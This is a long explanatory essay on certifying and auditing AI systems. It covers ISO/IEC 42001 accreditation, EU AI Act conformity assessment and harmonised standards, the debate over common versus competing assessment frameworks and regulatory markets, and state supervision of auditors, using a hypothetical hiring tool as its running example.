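ControlCase, a certifier in Virginia, applied to ANAB on 31 March 2025 for accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB publishes a list of applicants and invites comments on them, so a dissatisfied client or a competitor can object. It promises to respond to every comment that arrives within 30 days of the application.

To be accredited, a certifier must satisfy ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO/IEC 42006 and ANAB's own rules for the programme. An accreditation body's assessors normally examine the certifier's documents, visit its offices and watch its auditors audit a real client. UKAS calls this last step a witnessed assessment, and in September 2025 it was conducting such assessments in the UK, the US, China and India. Witnessing is probably the most informative step, because a certifier can have excellent written procedures and still send auditors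 who ask poor questions.

ControlCase gained its accreditation on 13 August 2026, about sixteen and a half months after it applied. ISO did not publish ISO/IEC 42006 until July 2025, so the rules were still changing when ControlCase applied, which may explain some of the delay.

Published announcements show that at least six certifiers are now accredited. ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditation council, RvA, have accredited BSI (2026). UKAS has also accredited LRQA, and ANAB has accredited DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and ControlCase. The sixth is the accounting firm Aprio, whose accreditation a trade publication reported in July in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

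The actual total is probably well above six. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers near the end of its pilot programme and 12 more working on their applications. BSI finished first, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (November 2025). ANAB also lists three other applicants for ISO/IEC 42001. These are still small numbers for a market meant to serve companies worldwide, and BSA's worry about a shortage of auditors remains reasonable.

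### From first audit to renewal

If the hiring software's vendor wants a certificate, it first agrees with the certifier on the audit's scope, which might be the entire company or only the team that builds hiring tools. The certifier then calculates how much time the audit needs.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first audit has two stages. In the first stage, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second, when they look for evidence that staff follow the procedures. The company must correct any major failure before it can be certified. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, so that the auditors aren't the only judges of their own work.

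A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year to check parts of the management system, and they conduct a broader audit before renewing the certificate. They can also make extra visits, for example to investigate a complaint. If the company no longer meets the requirements, the certifier can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope, and the company can appeal.

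Auditors visit once a year, but the software may change every week, so between visits customers depend on the company to follow its own procedures. Customers also need to check which systems the certificate covers, because a certificate for the company's customer-service chatbot is no evidence about its hiring software. They should also check who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

### The European Union's version

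The EU's AI Act makes a similar system part of the law. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so its requirements cover some, but not all, of what an ethics audit might examine. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Whether an outsider does the check depends on the type of system.

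| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Identifying faces at a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses | Hiring, credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws | Some medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

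The hiring software is in the second row, so its vendor can assess the product itself. An employer in the EU could lawfully buy a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants that no outside auditor had examined. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only listed uses that can involve a notified body.

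*Addressing the regulatory gap*, which examined a draft of the Act, cited critics who doubt that companies' self-assessments provide enough oversight.

The dates in the table also come from the omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards and many of the national authorities that should supervise compliance were not ready in time. The EU therefore postponed the rules until December 2027 for the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved AI in machinery to a separate set of rules.

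### How a notified body is designated

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its member state. The authority checks the company's competence, independence and confidentiality procedures. If satisfied, it designates the company and informs the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that only notified bodies may perform conformity assessments under the Act.

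The designation covers only particular types of AI, specified by codes that the omnibus introduced. Some codes describe the product or use and others the underlying technology. A body with expertise in facial recognition would not automatically be allowed to assess an AI system in a medical device. This limit sensibly refines the idea of a common standard, since an auditor who is competent in one area may not be competent in another.

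Accreditation can support an application for designation, but does not confer it. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that RvA had made it the first body accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. The accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by physical traits or behaviour. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation for the same three types, but neither company announced a designation.

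It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated so far. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 35 AI Act Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* sets out that the Commission must publish an up-to-date list. Progress appears to be slow, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that would designate these bodies.

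To avoid a shortage, the omnibus lets some notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, provided that authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, they can use a single application for designation under both laws, which should save time. However, the first outside assessors of AI in medical devices may have less expertise in AI than in the devices themselves.

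### Harmonised standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that training data must be suitable and that people must be able to oversee the system. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these requirements into specifications that engineers can apply and auditors can check. The Commission requests the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and publishes references to the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a standard, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in other ways, but it must then show that it meets the requirements.

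The standards are well behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a certificate for it gives a provider no presumption of compliance with the Act.

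The delay affects who has to do the assessments. A provider of biometric AI can assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that the Commission has adopted instead. Unless these are ready by December 2027, the provider will need a notified body. Similarly, some makers of regulated products can avoid an outside assessment only by applying standards that cover all the technical requirements for high-risk AI. BSA treats the lack of common standards as a reason not to require outside audits, but in these cases EU law requires them because of that lack.

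How the standards are made has also drawn criticism. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness from the organisations that write them. The request matters because a standard on bias or human oversight may involve moral choices, which some critics think standards bodies should not make at all.

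### Good procedures and bad systems

The main objection to the international system is that certifying a management system shows only that a company has procedures and follows them, not that a particular AI system treats people well.

The hiring tool, for example, failed the four-fifths rule but passed the equal-opportunity test. The vendor could record both results, decide that equal chances for qualified applicants mattered more, explain why and appoint someone to monitor the tool. The vendor might well then deserve a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no minimum impact ratio. A competitor could give priority to the four-fifths rule instead and deserve a certificate too.

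This weakens two of the arguments for a common standard. The hospital could compare how carefully the two vendors manage their AI, but not how their products treat applicants. Neither vendor could choose an easier framework, but each could still choose a definition of fairness that is easier to meet within the common one.

Certificates are also easy to misread. According to ControlCase's announcement, certification lets organisations demonstrate that "their AI systems are developed, deployed, and governed responsibly". A hospital could reasonably take this as a statement about the hiring software, but the audit supports a narrower claim about the organisation's management.

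Still, an audit of procedures has advantages, though it doesn't replace examining the system. Test results soon go out of date, and a company with good procedures is more likely to test the next version. An auditor can also hardly rely on a vendor's test results without knowing how the vendor produced them.

Advocates can reply that standards bodies are free to add requirements for products and tests. The AI Act already does this in part. When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines the technical documentation and can have full access to the training and testing data. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests of its own. If other methods are insufficient, it can also ask for access to the trained model. These powers are much closer than an inspection of policies to the white-box access an ethics auditor would want.

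Some certifiers sell product tests separately. BSI, for example, offers to test algorithms and data sets to see whether a system performs as intended in real conditions. A buyer could ask for such a test along with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but would still have to agree with the seller on what the system should achieve.

So far, however, the common standards are much further along for management than for products. EN 18286, the only harmonised standard in force, is another management standard. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) says it supports the Act's article requiring providers to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite, but the rest of that suite was unfinished as of October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as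 those behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do.

Completing the suite would give the vendor better criteria, but under the Act the vendor, not an outside auditor, would still apply them to the hiring tool. A hospital that wants independent evidence of how the tool treats women would have to ask for a test of the tool in addition to the vendor's certificate.

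## The case for several competing frameworks

The vendor of the hiring software could earn a certificate under the common standard while choosing its own definition of fairness. Advocates of a common standard hope that standards bodies will eventually close this gap. Pluralists doubt that these bodies can or should close it, and would rather keep several assessment frameworks in use. They argue that people disagree about morality, that the field still needs to learn which methods work, that uses of AI differ, and that companies may capture a single standard. These arguments support different arrangements, and some favour a partly common standard.

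### Disagreement about values

The hiring tool advanced a larger share of men than of women, but the same share of qualified men and qualified women. One person may think that equal chances for qualified people are all that fairness requires. Another may reply that women had fewer opportunities to gain the qualifications, and that an employer should not pass this disadvantage on. Further tests of the software won't settle their disagreement, because it is about what employers owe applicants. A committee that wrote either criterion into a compulsory standard would impose one side's answer on everyone.

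Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call these "hard normative questions". Answering one means endorsing a particular interpretation of a concept such as equality, or settling a trade-off between competing interests. They doubt that a general standard could answer them even if its drafters agreed, because a fair distribution depends on the application, the groups involved and what is being distributed.

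Many audit criteria are much less contested. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of steam boilers, which used to explode on riverboats. In 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, developed safety standards for them. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so there was little need for democratic oversight. Similarly, people with opposite views on fairness can agree that a vendor should keep records and carry out any human review it has promised.

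The argument also doesn't show that the company should choose the framework. If the vendor chooses, it decides the dispute between the two critics, presumably in its own favour, while the rejected applicants have no say. Moral disagreement is a better reason to let a legislature or court choose, or to show relying parties the results under more than one criterion.

### Whether standards bodies may settle such questions

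In the EU, who sets the standards is a legal problem as well as a moral one. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) expected that, under the Commission's first proposal, providers would follow the voluntary harmonised standards because this would be cheaper and safer than interpreting the law themselves. The real rule-making would therefore probably happen in two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, they concluded, and the European Parliament would have no binding veto over the results.

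The constitutional argument starts from the limits that EU law places on handing public powers to private bodies. The system of harmonised standards depends on treating the standards as private documents that courts do not review. However, the EU's Court of Justice has gradually accepted that some private standard-setters act as rule-makers and that courts must be able to scrutinise them. If so, the Commission may have unlawfully delegated its own rule-making power. The AI Act makes this problem worse because it covers fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU requirements, had never before served to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

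Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a legal risk rather than a settled rule, and the system has since become more open. In March 2024 the Court held that the public must have free access to harmonised standards, which makes the rules easier to read but gives the public no say in writing them. The Commission has also become more involved. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, quote its statement that it takes part in AI standardisation "much more than usual", with several officials following the discussions. This gives elected governments more influence, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that this interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation more broadly.

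Standards bodies have often avoided hard moral questions. Laux and colleagues give the example of ISO 26000, ISO's document on social responsibility. ISO's consumer policy committee wanted a standard that companies could be certified against. A second advisory group, which included labour, environmental and consumer groups as well as business, recommended guidance only. It argued that ISO "does not have the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations", which were for governments to define. ISO followed this advice, and it regards any offer to certify a company against ISO 26000 as a misrepresentation.

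ISO has been similarly cautious about AI. Its 2021 technical report on bias describes several fairness metrics without defining fairness. After nine months of work on its ethics guidelines, the EU's 52-member expert group on AI could not agree on any uses of AI to rule out absolutely. Laux and colleagues expect European standards bodies to record whatever agreement already exists and leave the rest to companies, which have no better claim to decide than the standards bodies do.

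However, Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default" rather than competing frameworks. Standards would require every provider to carry out and report a minimum set of tests. The provider would give the results to the organisations using the system, the people it affects, courts and regulators. People with the authority to decide would then judge whether the results were acceptable. The hiring tool's vendor would have to disclose both the impact ratio of 0.76 and the equal 75 per cent rates, rather than only the figure it preferred.

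This compromise is persuasive because the two critics can accept the same figures while disagreeing about what to conclude from them. But a hospital may lack the expertise to judge the figures, and someone still has to decide which applicants are qualified. The compromise also sets one common standard for evidence, though not for verdicts.

Criticism of private standard-setting can also apply to the case for competing frameworks. A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, argues that the AI Act risks relying too heavily on private governance for both standards and conformity assessments. Most rival frameworks also have private authors, who are often even less accountable to the public than CEN and CENELEC.

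### Learning which methods work

People who agree on values may still not know how to check an AI system against them. One audit firm might look for bias in a hiring tool by examining its training data, another by sending matched applications, and a third by interviewing rejected applicants. If a standard required only the first method, auditors would have little reason to improve the other two. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, observed that it is hard to write precise standards for a technology as new and complex as AI, and hard for such standards to address discrimination and invasion of privacy.

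A determined government can produce precise rules quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI, which produces text or images. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of those in the second. An auditor could easily check this, but Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown. A government that sets figures before knowing their effects may have to keep using the wrong ones.

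Learning may be possible without rival frameworks. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) accepts that shared methods are still emerging, but argues that standardisation is possible and necessary, and that reproducible technical checks can provide stable evidence. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that authorities, companies and affected people learn from applying the Act and share what they find, partly through open data. Standards bodies could then revise a common standard as evidence came in, though the missed deadlines for the EU's first AI standards suggest they might do so slowly.

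People can learn from rival frameworks only if the results can be compared fairly. Suppose careful vendors choose framework A because they expect to pass, while careless ones choose framework B. Tools certified under A will probably attract fewer complaints, even if A's auditors never find a fault. To learn which framework is better, an authority could have auditors from both examine the same sample of tools, or assign vendors to frameworks at random for a trial period. The auditors would also have to share their findings. Schiff and colleagues found that most auditors write reports only for the client, so much of what they could teach one another is lost.

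Variety might also protect against gaming. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines systems that developers fit too closely to a specified metric, at the expense of the broader aim behind it. It questions whether leaving the choice of metrics to standards bodies gives citizens enough legal protection, because the consequences for AI can be harder to predict than those of other technical standards. Additional metrics would make it harder for the hiring tool's vendor to pass by advancing a few more unqualified women, as long as the vendor had to report all of them. A vendor that could choose its framework would need to tune the product to only one.

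### Different uses, different criteria

An auditor of hiring software needs to compare how it treats different groups of applicants. An auditor of a system that reads medical scans needs to know, among other things, how many tumours it misses and whether it works on patients unlike those in its training data. For a frontier model, an auditor may want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. No single list of tests would serve all three purposes, and a standard general enough to cover them would have to leave out most of the detail.

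This argument is correct, but it supports specialised frameworks rather than competing ones. A hospital buying a diagnostic system does not choose between a medical framework and a hiring framework, because only the medical one applies. Having five medical frameworks would help the hospital only if one of the other arguments also held.

Specialised fields need common standards as well. Laux and colleagues give the example of AI tools built to diagnose COVID-19 and predict patients' risks. Several reviews found that none of the tools made a real difference and that some were potentially harmful. One major cause was poor data. Hospitals and researchers had recorded and documented their data in different ways, which made the data hard to find, combine and check for bias. A shared way of documenting data would have helped all the developers, whatever criteria each tool then had to meet.

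An employer might rank applicants with the same general-purpose model that a clinic uses to summarise patients' notes. The model's developer can't test it for every use, so an audit of the model can't replace an audit of each application. These audits have to be compatible, which would be easier if they used common definitions and records.

### One target for capture

Capture occurs when companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. A single standard is an attractive target because a company that weakens one clause benefits wherever the standard applies.

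Companies already have advantages in standard-setting. Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) said that civil society faces prohibitive barriers to participating meaningfully in the EU's work on AI standards, including the time required, the opaque process and the dominance of industry voices. Even reading the standards can be expensive. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022.

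According to Hennessy and Mügge, more than 1,000 experts participate in the European committee on AI standards, including many from large technology companies. Civil-society groups allege that these companies have co-opted the process. The allegation is unproven, and standard-setting is so confidential that Hennessy and Mügge had to rely partly on ten off-the-record interviews. But the European Commission raised a related concern in 2022, when it complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI, another European standards body, than the bodies representing all stakeholders. The EU then allowed only national standards bodies to make decisions on the standards it requests. Outsiders have fewer rights at the international level, where some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests to participate, including from the European Trade Union Confederation.

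These are good reasons to worry about a single standard, but several frameworks may be easier for vendors to capture. A vendor that can choose its framework needs to find only one lenient option, while weakening a common standard would require outmanoeuvring a large committee. Several committees are also harder to monitor, especially for a consumer group that can barely afford to follow one. Competition protects against capture only when a vendor can't rely on a lenient framework alone, for example because the government can reject that framework or because buyers also see results from stricter ones.

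### Frameworks now in use

Companies can already choose among many frameworks. Five of them show how much they differ:

| Framework | Owner | What it covers | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | The standards arm of IEEE, an engineers' association | The ethics of AI products, including bias, privacy, transparency and accountability | A certificate |
| ForHumanity's audit criteria | ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation | Particular AI systems and the organisations responsible for them | A certificate from a licensed certification body |
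| AI Verify | Singapore's government, which set up a foundation to develop it | AI systems, through technical tests and checks of procedures | A test report, without an ethical pass mark |
| AI Risk Management Framework | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | An organisation's management of AI risks | Voluntary guidance, without a certificate |
| AIUC-1 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up | AI agents, which carry out tasks for a business | A certificate |

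Some of these frameworks can be used together. A vendor could organise its work with NIST's guidance, test its product with AI Verify and then seek a certificate from an auditor who uses ForHumanity's criteria. NIST's framework could hardly settle a dispute about the hiring tool, because, as Hadfield and Clark point out, it calls for developers to identify and reduce risks but gives no technical detail on what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable.

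ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) aims for much more definite results. An organisation either complies with each criterion or does not. ForHumanity drafts the criteria with a pool of more than 1,500 contributors, examines and certifies individual auditors, and licenses the bodies that employ them. It often requires a company to hold several certificates, because a system that complies with the AI Act could still break data protection law. ForHumanity wants audits to be compulsory and governments to approve the criteria, so it does not advocate unrestricted choice.

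AIUC-1 comes from a company with a financial interest in the results. An insurer that has to cover losses caused by certified agents has a reason to tighten the criteria. In October 2026 the company gained an established partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the two had launched a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

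Business risk and ethics only partly overlap. Unfair rejections are a business risk for an employer if the applicants sue. Most applicants will never find out why the software scored them poorly, so they won't sue, and an insurer will have little reason to care. A certificate of this kind could be valuable to the hospital as a buyer but offer little protection to its job applicants.

### Regulatory markets

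The most developed proposal for competition between frameworks is the regulatory market. Hadfield is a legal scholar and Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a market could regulate. They want to combine the technical skill of private firms with the legitimacy of elected governments. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it requires. These can be figures, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as a ban on hiring practices that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group.
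2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit organisations, apply for licences. Each must demonstrate that its methods achieve the required outcomes. The government licenses several in each field.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Each company chooses one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It may also develop new tools, such as software that continually samples a system's decisions.
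5. The government checks the outcomes among each regulator's clients. If they fall short, it can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The private regulators audit companies and also write rules. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, the 2020 version of the proposal, distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, determines the outcomes. California's SB 813 includes part of the proposal.

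Hadfield and Clark illustrate the international version with seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups comparably. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the systems in use, and one convenes jury-like panels. Country A licenses all seven. Country B distrusts the panels and licenses the other six. Country C doesn't think checking training data is enough, so it licenses only the statistical testers and the panels. A company that hires a statistical tester can sell in all three countries, but one that relies on the panels alone can't sell in country B. Each country also keeps its own demographic targets.

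Governments could disagree about values without each requiring a completely separate audit. Within a country, though, the model offers variety in methods but very little in values, because every licensed regulator would work towards the outcome the government had set. The two critics of the hiring tool would therefore have to persuade their government.

### The race to the bottom

Private regulators would sell their services to the companies they regulate. A company may prefer a cheap and lenient regulator, and other regulators may have to become more lenient to keep their clients, which critics call a race to the bottom.

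Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the government would revoke the licence of any regulator that missed the required outcomes. They add that each regulator would have a reason to expose competitors that cheat, and that the government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

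The reply works only if the government can measure the outcomes. Suppose it requires that the rates at which qualified men and women advance differ by no more than five percentage points. Inspectors sample 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women who applied to one regulator's clients, and find that 75 of the men and 65 of the women advanced. This ten-point gap is twice the limit, but if the true gap were exactly five points, samples of this size would still show a gap of ten or more about one time in five by chance. With 2,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce such a result. The government therefore needs large samples before it can fairly revoke a licence, and it also has to establish who was qualified.

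Some outcomes can't be counted. To address the risk that frontier models help terrorists make biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators try to make a model behave dangerously, which is called red-teaming, instead of waiting for attacks. An expert group would judge whether the regulators' work justified high confidence that the model was safe from such misuse. This may be the best available approach, but the experts would be evaluating the regulators' methods rather than their results, so a regulator could persuade them and keep its licence without having reduced the risk.

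The threat to revoke a regulator's licence must also be credible. If one regulator supervised half the market, the government might hesitate to close it down, so Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share. They also acknowledge that only two or three companies may develop a particular type of AI, too few to support competing regulators. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings of what can happen when governments supervise private intermediaries poorly.

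The reply is therefore fairly strong for self-driving cars, whose accidents are hard to hide and frequent enough to count. It's weaker for hiring, where the necessary records are often missing. It hardly works for values such as dignity, because people don't agree on how to measure them.

### Five forms of coexistence

Several frameworks can coexist in at least five ways, and the arguments for pluralism do not support them equally:

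| Form | How it works | Strongest argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | A company chooses any framework, or none | Learning, if auditors share their results |
| Licensed competition | Government sets outcomes and licenses several private regulators | Learning, if outcomes are measurable |
| Mutual recognition | One jurisdiction accepts audits done under another's framework | Moral disagreement between societies |
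| Common core with modules | All auditors apply shared requirements, plus criteria for a sector or a set of values | Fit, and moral disagreement |
| Ratings side by side | Several bodies rate the same system, and all the results are public | Moral disagreement, and capture |

Free choice is roughly what exists now wherever the law doesn't require an audit. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) places regulatory markets on a range from complete self-governance to government mandates with punitive enforcement. Free choice lies near the self-governance end. Buyers can impose some discipline by refusing weak certificates, but the four arguments give free choice little support in practice, because auditors seldom share their results and a company needs only one lenient framework.

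Licensed competition removes some of that freedom by making every framework serve the same public goals. Under mutual recognition, countries keep separate goals but accept each other's audits when the goals are close enough. For example, a country that prohibits discrimination by social class could accept a foreign audit of the hiring vendor's record-keeping, but it would need its own check for class discrimination if the foreign framework ignored it.

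ForHumanity's criteria have a common core and local modules. The core includes governance, oversight, accountability and transparency, while the modules follow each jurisdiction's laws and moral framework on matters such as which groups are protected. ForHumanity supports gender equality, but states in its manual that it will omit this principle from the criteria for jurisdictions that do not share it. An auditor there might certify the hiring tool without ever comparing women with men. Disclosure by default could prevent this if the core required the comparison and the local module set only how large a gap is acceptable.

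Side-by-side ratings would let a hospital see that an AI tool met one definition of fairness and failed another, without requiring an official decision on which was right. A rating body would also gain less by lowering its requirements, since stricter ratings would remain visible. This works only if vendors can't choose which ratings appear. It could be expensive, because each body would have to audit the same system. Sharing test results and records could avoid much of the expense, but the bodies would then need a common standard for the evidence, and a mistake in that standard could distort every rating.

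## The case for state supervision of auditors

Somebody has to check that auditors do their work properly, whatever framework they apply. In the international system, accreditation bodies do this, and they answer mainly to one another. Advocates of state supervision want a public authority to register auditors, inspect their work and punish those who neglect it. Some also want government scientists to test the AI systems directly.

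Supporters of state supervision mainly argue that an auditor's mistakes harm people who had no say in choosing the auditor. Suppose an audit firm overlooks that a vendor's hiring software lowers scores for career breaks, which women take more often than men. The vendor gets a favourable report and the firm gets its fee, while the loss falls on applicants, who will probably never hear of the firm. If another month of testing would have cost $50,000 and spared 1,000 women an average of $200 each in lost earnings, the benefit would have been four times the cost. But neither the vendor nor the firm would have gained by paying for the extra testing. A public authority could require it on the applicants' behalf.

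Auditors have reputations to lose. The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, recalls in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had concealed huge debts. The case is at least as good an argument for supervision as for relying on reputation, because Andersen approved the accounts despite the risk to its name, and investors had lost their money before the firm collapsed. Reputation probably restrains ethics auditors even less, because unfair rejections come to light less often than false accounts.

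### How the United States supervises financial auditors

Until 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves, partly by reviewing one another's firms. After the collapse of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The board is a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints its five members and must approve its rules and budget. Only two members may be present or former certified public accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority.

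A firm must register with the board before it may audit a listed company. It must follow the board's auditing standards and open its files to inspectors, who visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The inspectors select some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff to check whether the evidence supports the opinion the firm signed. The board publishes a report on each inspection, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the faults within 12 months. It can fine a firm, cancel its registration or bar individual accountants from the work, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

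Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee based on their market value. They can't withhold the fee when they dislike the inspectors' findings. But they still hire their own auditors, and the inspectors still find deficient audits every year.

The PCAOB can stop a firm from auditing listed companies by revoking its registration. Accreditation bodies usually lack this power, so a certifier that loses its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 may keep issuing certificates without it.

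The comparison with AI is weaker on criteria. A PCAOB inspector can check an auditor's treatment of a lease against the accounting standard for leases. An inspector of AI audits could confirm that the auditor had correctly calculated a hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.76, but would often have no binding rule for deciding whether 0.76 was acceptable.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with accreditation in tiers. Tiers make sense because the four assurance levels in their proposal require different work. A small firm with good testers could manage a level 1 audit. At level 2, auditors also read the developer's unredacted safety case, its full argument that a system is safe enough. That requires secure facilities and people who can judge an argument as well as run a test. With a single licence, the small firm would either be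 barred from level 1 audits or be allowed to take on higher-level audits it isn't equipped to do.

Supervision gets harder at level 3, where a lead auditor would work with many subcontractors. An accreditor that examined only the lead firm might never meet the people who did the most difficult tests.

Such a body needn't be a government agency (the PCAOB isn't one), but it would need legal powers. Without them, a developer could hire a firm the body had rejected.

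### Five state laws

None of the American state laws passed in 2026 creates an equivalent of the PCAOB. Five of them, in three states, deal with outside auditors or lay the groundwork for supervising them.

| Law | Who must undergo an audit | Who may audit | Who sees the result | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models, every year | Any competent and independent third party | State officials and the public, with redactions | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
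| California SB 813 | Nobody | Any auditor, but the state designates some as independent verification organisations | The law doesn't say | Designation criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors, for audits of controls that state law requires | The auditee | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots that admit children, every two years | Independent third parties, who must register from 2029 | The Attorney General and the public, in summary | First audits due by 1 January 2029 |
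| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Subject of a study | Not settled | Study due by 1 November 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York had already imposed safety duties on large developers, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that only Illinois requires an independent audit of compliance.

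Under the Illinois act, each developer must publish and follow a framework for identifying catastrophic risks and guarding against them. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, assesses its internal controls and explains any material deviation. Because the developer writes the framework and sets its thresholds, a company with lenient thresholds could pass. The audit is more useful for catching a company that promises tests and doesn't run them.

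The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require auditors to read the files on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

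Illinois lets the developer choose a competent auditor. The auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting people with frontier safety expertise, but no official approves it in advance. The penalties also fall on the developer, at up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to arrange an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a first fine could cost less than a thorough audit.

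California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

SB 813 lets auditors obtain official recognition as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designation and to write procedures for suspending or ending it, for example after a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Applicants must explain their tests, methods and qualifications. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their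 funding. The law sets no date for the first designation.

A developer might voluntarily hire an IVO because an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

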